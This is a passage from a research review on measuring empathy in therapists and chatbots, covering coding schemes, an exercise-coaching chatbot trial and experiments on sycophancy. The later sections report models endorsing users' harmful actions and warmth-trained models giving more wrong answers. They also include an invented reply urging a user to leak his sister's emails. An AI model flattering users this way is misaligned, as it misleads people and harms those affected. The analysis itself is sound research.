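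Two studies show more directly how much the choice of rater matters. In *Empathy and outcome in brief focal dynamic therapy*, patients, therapists and supervisors used the same scale to rate the same sessions from 59 patients' therapy. The three groups did not agree significantly, and only the patients' ratings correlated with any of the outcomes. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reports a correlation of only 0.12 between patients' ratings of clinicians and clinicians' ratings of themselves. Clinicians gave themselves an average of 62, while their patients gave them 85. Only the patients' ratings were associated with patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation.

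When therapists rate their own empathy, they may be rating what they tried to do. In the role-play experiment *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher when their task was to focus on emotions than when it was to focus on solutions. Clients' ratings of the therapists hardly differed between the two tasks, at 58.4 and 58.2 on the main scale.

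Together, these results are the best evidence in favour of empathy ratings from recipients. Clients' ratings of how well their therapist understood them help predict their outcomes, and nobody else's ratings seem to predict them better.

### Why empathy may not be the cause

A correlation of 0.28 doesn't show that empathy caused clients to improve. An article from BACP, the British professional body for counsellors, points out that clients who do better in therapy may like their therapists more. Clients who are easier to help may also be easier to understand.

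*Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals of Mental Health* reports that, on a crisis helpline, ratings of counsellors' empathy were unrelated to callers' distress at the start of the call, but higher ratings went with lower distress at the end. The correlations with distress at the end were −0.41 and −0.44 on two empathy scales, and −0.23 on a third, which was not significant. So the link isn't just due to counsellors seeming more empathic to callers who were calm from the beginning. But a call that ends well may also make the counsellor sound better in retrospect.

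Some of the outcomes are close to opinions of the therapist. The 2011 analysis counted client satisfaction as an outcome, and empathy was slightly more predictive of such broad measures. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction begins to overlap with empathy. A client who rates a therapist highly for understanding will probably also report being satisfied, whether or not the client's depression has improved.

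It is also unclear whether the client's rating measures empathy in particular. In an early review of more than 20 studies, mostly using the Relationship Inventory, empathy correlated at 0.62 with the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with positive regard. Suppose that genuineness predicts outcome exactly as well as empathy does, at 0.31. The correlation between empathy and outcome among clients who see their therapists as equally genuine would then be

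(0.31 − 0.62 × 0.31) / √((1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.31²)) = 0.16

which is about half the original figure. Allowing for positive regard as well would probably reduce it further. The halo effect that makes chatbot ratings hard to interpret was therefore present in ratings of therapists too. A general sense of a good relationship may do most of the predicting, which is still useful to a clinic that wants an early warning of failing therapy.

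These findings support some ratings of chatbots more than others. Clients in the 2018 analysis had an average of 25 sessions, according to Mad in America, and rated a therapist who had responded to their own problems. The nearest equivalent is a user who rates a chatbot after weeks of use. Observers' ratings also predicted outcomes in therapy, but those observers typically had training and listened to recordings of sessions, whereas an untrained crowd worker reads only one reply to a stranger.

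### The dispute over "accurate empathy"

Observers' ratings were criticised soon after they became popular. In the 1960s, Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff developed scales for rating a quality that Truax called "accurate empathy". Trained raters listened to excerpts of two to five minutes from therapy sessions and judged whether the therapist's response detracted from what the client had expressed, matched it or took it further.

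A rater has to know what the client said to judge whether a response is accurate. But when Truax removed the clients' statements from recordings in a 1966 experiment, raters gave the therapists much the same scores. In a 1970 critique, Joseph Chinsky and Julian Rappaport argued that if raters didn't need to hear the client, the scale must be measuring some other quality of the therapist.

They also doubted the scale's reliability, because studies often used many excerpts from only a few therapists. Suppose two raters score 50 excerpts from each of six therapists. If both raters like one therapist's warm voice and dislike another's flat one, their scores will agree on 100 excerpts. Two shared opinions about voices will then look like 100 separate agreements about empathy.

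One weakness of the experiment is that a good reflection repeats much of what the client said, so raters could partly reconstruct the client's missing half of the conversation. Even so, they couldn't tell whether a fluent summary was wrong. They were most likely responding to the therapist's general manner, including warmth, confidence and tone of voice. Stoffman (1972) summarised the research of the time as showing that empathy, positive regard and genuineness were related to outcome "in combination", which also suggests that raters and researchers had trouble separating them.

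The Therapist Empathy Scale has nine items, which trained observers rate from 1 to 7 after watching a whole session. One item is whether the therapist speaks with energy and varies their pitch to suit the client's mood. *Formality in psychotherapy* used the scale to score 39 counselling sessions in Cantonese. The items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, so therapists who scored high for their voice mostly scored high on the other items too.

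Researchers could easily repeat Truax's experiment with chatbots. "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" sounds caring even to someone who hasn't seen the message it answers. If proxy raters gave such replies the same scores with and without the user's message, their ratings would be weak evidence of whether the chatbot had understood the user.

### How coders score motivational interviewing

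Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure whether to change a habit, such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying arguments. Its developers needed to check whether counsellors were doing this, so they developed coding systems, which are now the most widely used way to record therapists' reflections.

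The two main coding systems are the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) and the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). MISC coders mark what the counsellor does and whether the client's words favour change ("change talk") or the status quo ("sustain talk"). The MITI is shorter and covers only the counsellor.

In an invented example, a client says, "I know I should drink less, but wine is the only thing that gets me to sleep." The first half of the sentence is change talk and the second half is sustain talk. A MITI coder would label possible replies like this:

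| Counsellor's reply | Code |
|---|---|
| "Wine helps you sleep." | Simple reflection |
| "You'd like to be able to sleep without relying on it." | Complex reflection |
| "What else have you tried?" | Question |
| "You've thought hard about this." | Affirmation (adherent) |
| "It's up to you what you change." | Emphasising autonomy (adherent) |
| "Stop keeping wine in the house." | Persuasion without permission (non-adherent) |
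| "You're just making excuses." | Confrontation (non-adherent) |

A simple reflection restates what the client said, while a complex one adds a guess at what the client meant. "Adherent" acts are ones the method encourages, and "non-adherent" acts go against it. Advice isn't always non-adherent, because a counsellor can ask permission before giving it.

Coders then turn the counts into summary figures. If a counsellor makes 12 simple and 8 complex reflections and asks 10 questions, the ratio of reflections to questions is 20 / 10 = 2, and 8 / 20 = 40% of the reflections are complex. The coder also gives the whole excerpt global scores from 1 to 5, including one for empathy, so the MITI contains both approaches this report compares, ratings and coded behaviour. A counsellor can make many reflections and still get a low global score for empathy if the reflections are mechanical or miss the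 point.

When the counsellor is a language model, a single summary figure based on these counts could make the same replies look like very good or very poor motivational interviewing. The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study paraphrased in nearly every reply. They would have an excellent ratio of reflections to questions, but mainly because they rarely asked questions. Most of the replies also contained advice, which a MITI coder would often mark as non-adherent unless the person had asked for it.

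### Counting reflections

Reflections are the behaviour that therapists most associate with empathy, but their number barely predicts how clients do. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.02 at most.

| What researchers compared reflections with | Average correlation |
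|---|---|
| What the client did next in the session | −0.01 |
| The client's own view of how helpful a reflection was | 0.04 |
| Productive behaviour by the client over the whole session | 0.14 |
| Outcomes just after the session | 0.01 |
| Outcomes after therapy | 0.03 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. Complex reflections predicted outcomes no better than simple ones. Reflections that picked up on the client's change talk (0.12) or summarised several things the client had said (0.15) did slightly better, but neither correlation was significant.

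This weakens the case for replacing empathy ratings with counts of empathic behaviour. Ratings of empathy predicted outcomes moderately well (0.28), while counts of reflections did not predict them (0.02). Robert Elliott and Arthur Bohart worked on both this meta-analysis and the earlier ones on ratings. The two results come from different studies, and no one has compared ratings with counts on the same clients at this scale, but the difference is too large to ignore.

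The method may have lowered the average slightly. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, the researchers entered it as zero, although the true figure may have been small and positive. On the other hand, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that some disappointing results went unpublished. Elliott and colleagues think 0.02 is, if anything, too optimistic.

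A better explanation is that a count treats good and bad reflections alike. The paper describes two moments from the therapy of a client it calls Paula, each of which a coder would count as one reflection. In the first, Paula talks about becoming more assertive and worries about going too far. The therapist says Paula is trying to stand up for herself without imposing on others, and she readily agrees. In the second, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula sighs, stays silent for almost nine seconds and says "no".

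Whether a reflection worked therefore depends partly on what the client does next. The coding systems used in the meta-analysis mostly left out the opening the client had given, the therapist's tone, and whether the client accepted the reflection. The researchers also usually added up reflections over a whole session, so one that came at the right moment counted the same as one that interrupted. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists delivered reflections, and accuse the field of "premature quantification".

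Good therapists also adjust to their clients, which can hide the benefit of a technique. Suppose reflections help everyone, but therapists use more of them with clients who are struggling. Those clients may still end up worse off than others, so a high count of reflections would be associated with a poor outcome even though the reflections helped.

Clients also differ in what they perceive as empathy. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes earlier work that identified four kinds of empathy as therapy clients perceive it. Different clients valued a therapist who accurately understood what they said, seemed to share their feelings, disclosed something personal, or was simply attentive and supportive. A count of reflections would capture the first kind best and could miss the others entirely. A client's rating can cover all four, which may be one reason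 it predicts outcomes better.

The evidence is much stronger against simple counts than against coding itself. Codes that record whether the client confirmed a reflection might do better, but researchers have not yet shown that these codes predict outcomes. For now, a higher count of validations or paraphrases in a chatbot's replies is not evidence that the chatbot helps people more.

### Experiments with automated coaches

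An experiment can avoid the problem of therapists adjusting to their clients, because the researchers decide who gets which kind of response. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* describes two earlier experiments with automated motivational interviewing. A 2023 chatbot for smokers that generated reflections produced larger short-term gains in readiness and confidence to quit than a version that didn't. Older adults in France found a virtual exercise coach more empathic when it was non-directive, and this version also improved their motivation and confidence in overcoming obstacles. That study involved a single session, and its outcomes were attitudes measured a week later.

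*Invisible Impact* also followed people for six weeks and asked for their step counts. The team built three exercise coaches on WhatsApp, all using GPT-4o. The first had instructions not to be empathic. The second, "standard" version had general instructions to show empathy. The third, "empathetic" version also had a component modelled on how health professionals respond to patients.

This component first used a classifier to find openings in the user's message, such as "I could have done better". It then picked a type of response based on how often health professionals had chosen each type for that kind of opening. Finally, it gave GPT-4o a description of the chosen response to follow. The rest of the coaching was meant to stay the same, but the empathetic version sometimes prolonged the conversation with further questions.

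Participants used one version for a week before switching to the next, and went through all three versions twice. They talked to the chatbot every two days, and afterwards reported their steps and rated its advice. Of the 33 people who started, 16 left before trying every version, and the researchers excluded four more for incomplete surveys or a faulty setup. The remaining 13 were mostly in their twenties, and all wanted to be more active.

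### What participants noticed

Participants struggled to tell the versions apart. In the weekly surveys, they rated the chatbot's empathy at an average of 4.62 for the non-empathetic version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the empathetic one. This is the expected order, but each average has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the order could easily have been different. In interviews, many participants said they hadn't noticed any change. One "did not really care about it being empathetic" because the chatbot was there to get them moving.

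The non-empathetic version often scored slightly higher on other questions. It averaged 3.86 out of 5 for holding participants' interest, compared with 3.78 for the empathetic version, and 3.72 for relieving stress, compared with 3.22. None of the differences between the three versions was significant in the team's main comparison, so the ratings don't show that participants preferred the non-empathetic version. But they also gave little reason to choose the empathetic one.

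Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 of the conversations on the three EPITOME mechanisms. The non-empathetic version had significantly lower scores on all three. The standard and empathetic versions did not differ significantly, so the component based on health professionals made little detectable difference to the scores. In effect, the study compared two levels of expressed empathy.

The researchers also found that conversations Gemini scored as warmer got higher ratings for useful advice, with a rank correlation of 0.25. They take this as a sign that empathy benefits people who don't notice it, but the comparison between versions doesn't support that. The non-empathetic version had the least warmth but the highest average usefulness rating, at 4.06, against 3.96 for the standard version and 3.87 for the empathetic one. The correlation must therefore come from differences between people or between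 conversations with the same version. For example, someone who enjoys chatting to the coach may tell it more, get warmer replies and also rate its advice highly.

### What 13 people can show about step counts

Participants' daily steps fell by 96 on average during the weeks they used the non-empathetic chatbot, and rose by 82 with the standard version and 99 with the empathetic one. These changes are the evidence that the empathetic versions got people to walk more, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the standard version had the highest average step count, at 5,217 a day.

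The uncertainty is much larger than the effect. The paper gives margins of 1,346 steps for the non-empathetic version and 824 for the empathetic one. If these are 95% confidence intervals, like the margins for the weekly surveys, the difference between the two versions is 99 + 96 = 195 steps, with a margin of roughly

√(1,346² + 824²) = 1,578

The true difference could then be almost 1,800 steps a day in favour of the empathetic version or almost 1,400 in favour of the non-empathetic one. A review cited in the paper found that older chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials, so the study can't rule out an effect of empathy nearly twice that size in either direction.

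Participants' daily step counts rose by about 69 for each day they had been in the study. Over six weeks that would come to about 2,900 more steps a day, far more than any difference between the versions. Some participants credited the regular check-ins, which all three versions made, and one felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask again. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the rise could also have come from counting steps, the weather or having signed up to become more active.

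The evidence is a little better for what participants intended to do. Their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could both grew faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. The difference for each was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or about half a point over six weeks (p = 0.031 and 0.047). However, the team collected four measures and compared two versions with the non-empathetic one. If it ran all eight tests, and they were independent, there would be a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if empathy had no effect.

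The dropout figures are weak evidence of a difference between the versions, because only 18 people dropped out. Nine of them (50%) had last talked to the non-empathetic version, six (33%) to the standard one and three (17%) to the empathetic one. If all three versions were equally likely to be the last, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

Another problem is that the versions always rotated in the same order. Participants started with different versions, but the empathetic week always followed a standard week, and the non-empathetic week always followed an empathetic one. If an empathetic week left people unusually active, their steps might fall back the next week, and the drop would look like an effect of the non-empathetic version. Using all six possible orders would have helped separate the effect of each version from the effect of the one before it.

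The study is therefore good evidence that an annotator can detect differences in wording that users barely notice, but it provides almost no evidence on whether those differences change how much people walk. A similar study would need about 65 times as much data, or some 850 participants who finished, to shrink the margin of error from 1,578 steps to 195.

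## Sycophancy: when validation pleases the user and misleads

A chatbot is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views or actions that the facts or good judgement don't support. The exercise-coaching study was too small to show whether empathy helped anyone, but experiments on sycophancy are larger and have clearer results. In these experiments, the replies that people rated higher also made them less willing to repair a conflict.

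Early research on sycophancy mainly tested whether models accept false statements, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's behaviour or self-image. In one of their examples, a Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The top human comment said it was, because such parks expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't, and called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

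### Coding whether a reply endorses an action

Cheng and colleagues collected replies from 11 models to three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

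For the first and third sets, GPT-4o gave each reply one of four labels: it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to, endorsed it implicitly (for example, by helping without comment), or was neutral. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, two trained students labelled 800 replies as a check. Their kappa was only 0.31 with all four labels but 0.67 for the two explicit ones, where GPT-4o also agreed well with each student (0.70 and 0.86). The team therefore left out implicit and neutral replies:

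endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit refusals to endorse)

On the advice questions, the models endorsed users' actions 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for human replies from popular Reddit comments and advice columnists. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, or 2.2 times the human rate, not 48% higher as the paper describes it.

The last column of the table gives explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, including the implicit and neutral ones.

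| Writer | Advice questions | Harmful actions | Harmful actions, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 70% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 59% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 57% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small | 90% | 40% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 22% | 4.4% |
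| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 24% | 5.5% |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on which replies are counted. When GPT-5 took a clear position on a harmful action, it endorsed the action 57% of the time, about twice Claude's rate. But it took a clear position in only 502 of 6,421 replies, so across all replies it explicitly endorsed fewer actions than Claude did. Some of the other replies may have endorsed the action implicitly, but the students couldn't code that distinction reliably. The comparison with people is more secure, because on the advice questions nine of the 11 models explicitly endorsed more actions than people did, even as a share of all replies. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

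For the forum posts, the models had to give only a verdict, and on average they sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A model that guessed at random would have done so in about 50%, so poor moral judgement could produce the same figure as sycophancy. A later test in the benchmark *ELEPHANT* separates the two. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) explains that the test presents each conflict twice, once from each side. A model that backs the narrator both times is siding with whoever is asking. Wang found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

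### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

Cheng and colleagues then tested how endorsement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In one of the disputes, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read either a reply saying they were in the right or a reply saying they were in the wrong.

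In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to a version given the opposite instructions. Both versions were also instructed to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings when appropriate.

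The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
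| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. "Repair" combined three questions about whether the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

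The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. The drop of 0.49 was about 10%, which implies average willingness fell from roughly 4.9 to 4.4. The middle of the scale is 4, so people who had talked to the affirming chatbot were still, on average, slightly inclined to make amends.

The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving version making people more apologetic. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The live chats therefore show that endorsement changes people's minds, but the evidence that it misleads them comes mostly from the imagined disputes, where outside readers had judged who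 was at fault.

Participants in these experiments rated quality and trust but did not rate empathy separately. A halo effect would probably raise empathy ratings too, but the study didn't test this. The sycophantic chatbot's behaviour was realistic, because ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

Participants seem to have had trouble recognising flattery. In their written comments on the live chats, 7% of those who used the affirming chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% who said so of the disapproving one. Coding the messages separated the two versions much better. The affirming chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disapproving one did so far more often. Two experts who checked this code reached a kappa of 0.70.

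In the second experiment, people rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they were credited to a person rather than an AI, in line with the label effects described earlier. But the label had no significant effect on how far an affirming reply changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. Readers can therefore rate a reply lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

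*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people an immediate sense of emotional support, but over time they became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. A rating collected right after each chat would have recorded only the sense of support.

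### Stronger opinions and more certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots.

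Chatbots instructed to validate users left people with more extreme opinions and more certainty than the control conditions did. Extreme opinions aren't necessarily wrong, and someone with good evidence should be certain. But a chatbot that validates every user will make both supporters and opponents of gun control more confident, whatever the evidence is, so their extra confidence isn't evidence that either side is right.

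PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation made the conversations enjoyable. Participants also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*.

### Training a model to sound warmer

Cheng and Rathje's teams told chatbots to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models can become more sycophantic without any such instruction. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the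 rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that these models sounded warmer.

The team asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some tests, they added a sentence expressing the user's feelings or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

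| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models therefore gave about one extra wrong answer for every 13 plain questions, and one for every eight when the user sounded sad. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. Even 7.4 points is a substantial increase, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

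Some of the wrong answers would be dangerous to follow. Most models correctly answer that coughing cannot stop a heart attack, but the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study quotes a warmer model that called coughing "an interesting response" and then speculated about it.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so fine-tuning itself wasn't the problem. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after allowing for length. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had probably not lost the relevant knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but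 weaker and less consistent effect.

How much this matters for commercial chatbots is uncertain. Companies may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem, and people who want comfort often don't ask questions with a single correct answer. Still, the result shows that developers can't assume a change of style will leave the content unchanged, even when every training example was meant to preserve the facts.

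### Two replies with the same tactics

Behavioural coding doesn't automatically detect sycophancy. Under Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook, "Your anger makes sense" counts as validation whether the anger is justified or rests on a misunderstanding.

In an invented example, a man writes, "My sister told the whole family I'd been fired before I was ready to tell them. I still have her email password, so tonight I'm forwarding her private emails to everyone she knows."

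One reply reads, "I'm so sorry. She took away your chance to tell them yourself. You're not overreacting by being furious. Log out of her account, and tell her tomorrow how much this hurt." Another opens with the same two sentences, then continues, "You're not overreacting by getting her back. Send the messages tonight, before she changes her password."

Both replies consist of an emotional expression, a paraphrase, a validation and advice, so they share the string XPVA. "You're not overreacting" is one of the codebook's examples of validation. The codebook defines validation in terms of feelings, so a strict coder might hesitate over the second reply, but none of the other nine tactics fits the phrase better. The man may well prefer the second reply because it takes his side completely.

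Two more codes would separate the replies. The first records whether a reply validates a feeling, a belief or an action. The second records whether the facts in the conversation support what was validated, contradict it or leave the matter open.

| Code | "...by being furious" | "...by getting her back" |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | X, P, V, A | X, P, V, A |
| Object of validation | Feeling (anger) | Action (exposing her messages) |
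| Do the facts support it? | Yes, on his account of what she did | No, her breach of confidence doesn't justify a larger one |
| Advice about the plan | Against | In favour |

The last row matters because a reply can endorse a plan without validating anything. If the chatbot had left out the reassurance and only explained how to forward a large number of emails, the validation count would have been zero.

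Beliefs need their own category because they are easy to confuse with feelings. If the man had added that his sister was jealous of him, the reply "It hurts when someone is jealous of you" would sound like sympathy for a feeling, but it would also accept his explanation of her behaviour. A coder should record that the reply validated the belief and that the conversation doesn't show whether the belief is true.

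*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework from Cheng's group, offers a partial solution by coding emotional validation separately from moral endorsement and from accepting the user's framing. Accepting the framing means adopting an assumption that the reply ought to question. One user, after several bad falls on a longboard and a near miss with a car, asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for building confidence, while a human reply defended the fear as "a valuable friend". Across eight models, 90% of replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human replies, and 76% offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies.

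That framework still treats emotional validation as sycophancy whenever the reply contains no criticism. One of its examples is GPT-4o telling someone that it is "completely understandable" to feel anxious when a person doesn't text back. This seems harmless and probably kind. The gap between 76% and 22% shows that models validate feelings much more often than people do, but not how many of those validations were mistakes.

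The extra codes have drawbacks. Coders need to read the user's message as well as the reply, and the message gives only one side of the dispute. They can judge whether the man's anger fits his account, but his sister might say that their parents already knew. *ELEPHANT* presents disputes from both sides, and doing so here would show whether the chatbot also tells the sister that she did nothing wrong. Careful coders may also disagree about whether an action is justified because their values differ, and the students' low agreement on implicit endorsement suggests that coders would need detailed rules and practice. A fourth option for unclear cases would help with phrases such as "That makes total sense", which could refer to the anger or to the plan.

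### When validation is right

Validating a feeling is often the right response. Someone whose father has just died doesn't need a chatbot to examine whether their grief is proportionate. The man in the example has good reason to be angry, and a reply that denied it would be inaccurate and unkind. He may also be more likely to listen to advice against his plan if the reply first acknowledges what his sister did, though none of these experiments tested that.

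Endorsing a user's action can be right. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to leave a partner who hit her, "You did the right thing" is an accurate answer. A high endorsement rate is therefore only a warning sign, and establishing that the model is flattering people requires judging the individual cases.

A reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half sounded neutral and machine-like. The friendly tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. One of the friendly replies told the man who had announced the pregnancy that he was in the wrong, and ended with "I'm here for you". This is consistent with the fine-tuning results, because a warm tone may add little to the influence of a given message, while training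 a model to be warm can change which message it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

The hardest cases are feelings that depend on an unchecked belief. Suppose someone is furious that a friend missed their wedding, and doesn't know that the friend was in hospital. "Anyone would be hurt" is true, but on its own it may strengthen the belief that the friend didn't care. A reply that adds "Have you heard from her since?" acknowledges the hurt without taking a side. Model responses in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study rarely included questions of any kind.

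## How to build an evaluation that uses both ratings and codes

Suppose a charity for family carers is deciding whether a chatbot should answer some of the messages its volunteers answer now. It can ask carers to rate the chatbot's and the volunteers' replies, and it can code what each reply contains, but it has to make sure that any difference comes from the replies and not from the raters, the coders or the coding software.

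### Start from the decision

The charity can ask whether carers who know they are writing to a chatbot feel at least as well understood as carers who write to a volunteer. This is more useful than asking whether the chatbot is empathic, which wouldn't help the charity decide anything. To answer it, the charity needs ratings from carers who know whether a chatbot or a volunteer is replying. If the charity also worries that carers neglect their own health, coders can check whether the chatbot asks about this as often as volunteers do.

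The charity should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' answers about hip replacement using a margin of half a point either way on a four-point accuracy scale. GPT-4o and GPT-4 differed by 0.08 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.26. The whole interval lay within the margin, so the team could treat the two as equivalent. Without such a margin, a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small.

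The margin also determines the number of raters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% level, the charity needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 174

carers in each group. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many.

### Raters, labels and length

For this decision, carers should rate replies to their own messages, with the replies labelled as they will be in the service. The charity should randomly assign carers to a volunteer or the chatbot, because people who choose a chatbot may be more easily pleased by its replies. Raters and coders should be different people, because someone who has just marked three validations in a reply may then give it a higher empathy score.

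Giving a model a word limit isn't enough to control length, since GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study despite a limit of 150. An evaluator who wants replies of equal length has to count the words and generate new replies where necessary, because cutting a long reply may remove a tactic. Matching lengths is right for a question about wording. But if the real service would send long chatbot replies and short volunteer ones, it's better to leave the lengths alone and report them, because matched replies wouldn't test that service.

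A response's length affects how many codes it receives, as well as its ratings. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' second study, Qwen3's replies averaged 12.0 tactics in 120 words, and the Reddit comments averaged 7.2 tactics in 183 words. The model used 1.7 times as many tactics per reply, but 2.5 times as many per 100 words (10.0 against 3.9). An evaluator should report tactics both per reply and per 100 words.

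### Writing the codebook

Each code needs a definition, an example, and near misses, which are phrases that seem to fit the code but should be coded differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook has many near misses.

| Phrase | Tempting code | Code under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I wish I could help" | Assistance | Emotional expression, because it offers nothing |
| "I'm proud of you" | Emotional expression | Empowerment, always |
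| "Everything will be okay" | Empowerment | Reappraisal, because it changes the outlook |
| "Have you tried talking to someone" | Questioning | Questioning for the first three words, advice for the rest |

The charity would need some codes of its own, such as whether a reply asks about the carer's health and whether the carer had requested advice. It should also record what a reply validates, as explained in the section on sycophancy. A code for fit is harder to write but worth trying, and one version would record whether the reply uses a detail found only in this carer's message.

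The evaluator then has to choose a unit to code. Coding by phrase preserves the order of tactics and can separate two tactics within one sentence, but coders have to agree on where each phrase begins and ends. Sentences have fixed boundaries, which makes agreement easier to calculate. Gueorguieva and colleagues coded phrases but calculated reliability over 787 sentences.

For conversations, the turn is often the natural unit to code, and the coding should cover every turn. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, found that 94% of the failures it cited came after the chatbot's first reply, so an evaluation that coded only first replies would have missed these.

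### Training coders and reporting agreement

Coders should practise on replies from outside the study, discuss their disagreements, revise the rules, and then code a fresh sample independently. The evaluator must save those independent codes before anyone settles the differences. In the hip replacement study, three surgeons discussed each answer and recorded only their agreed score, so Alalman and colleagues couldn't calculate reliability.

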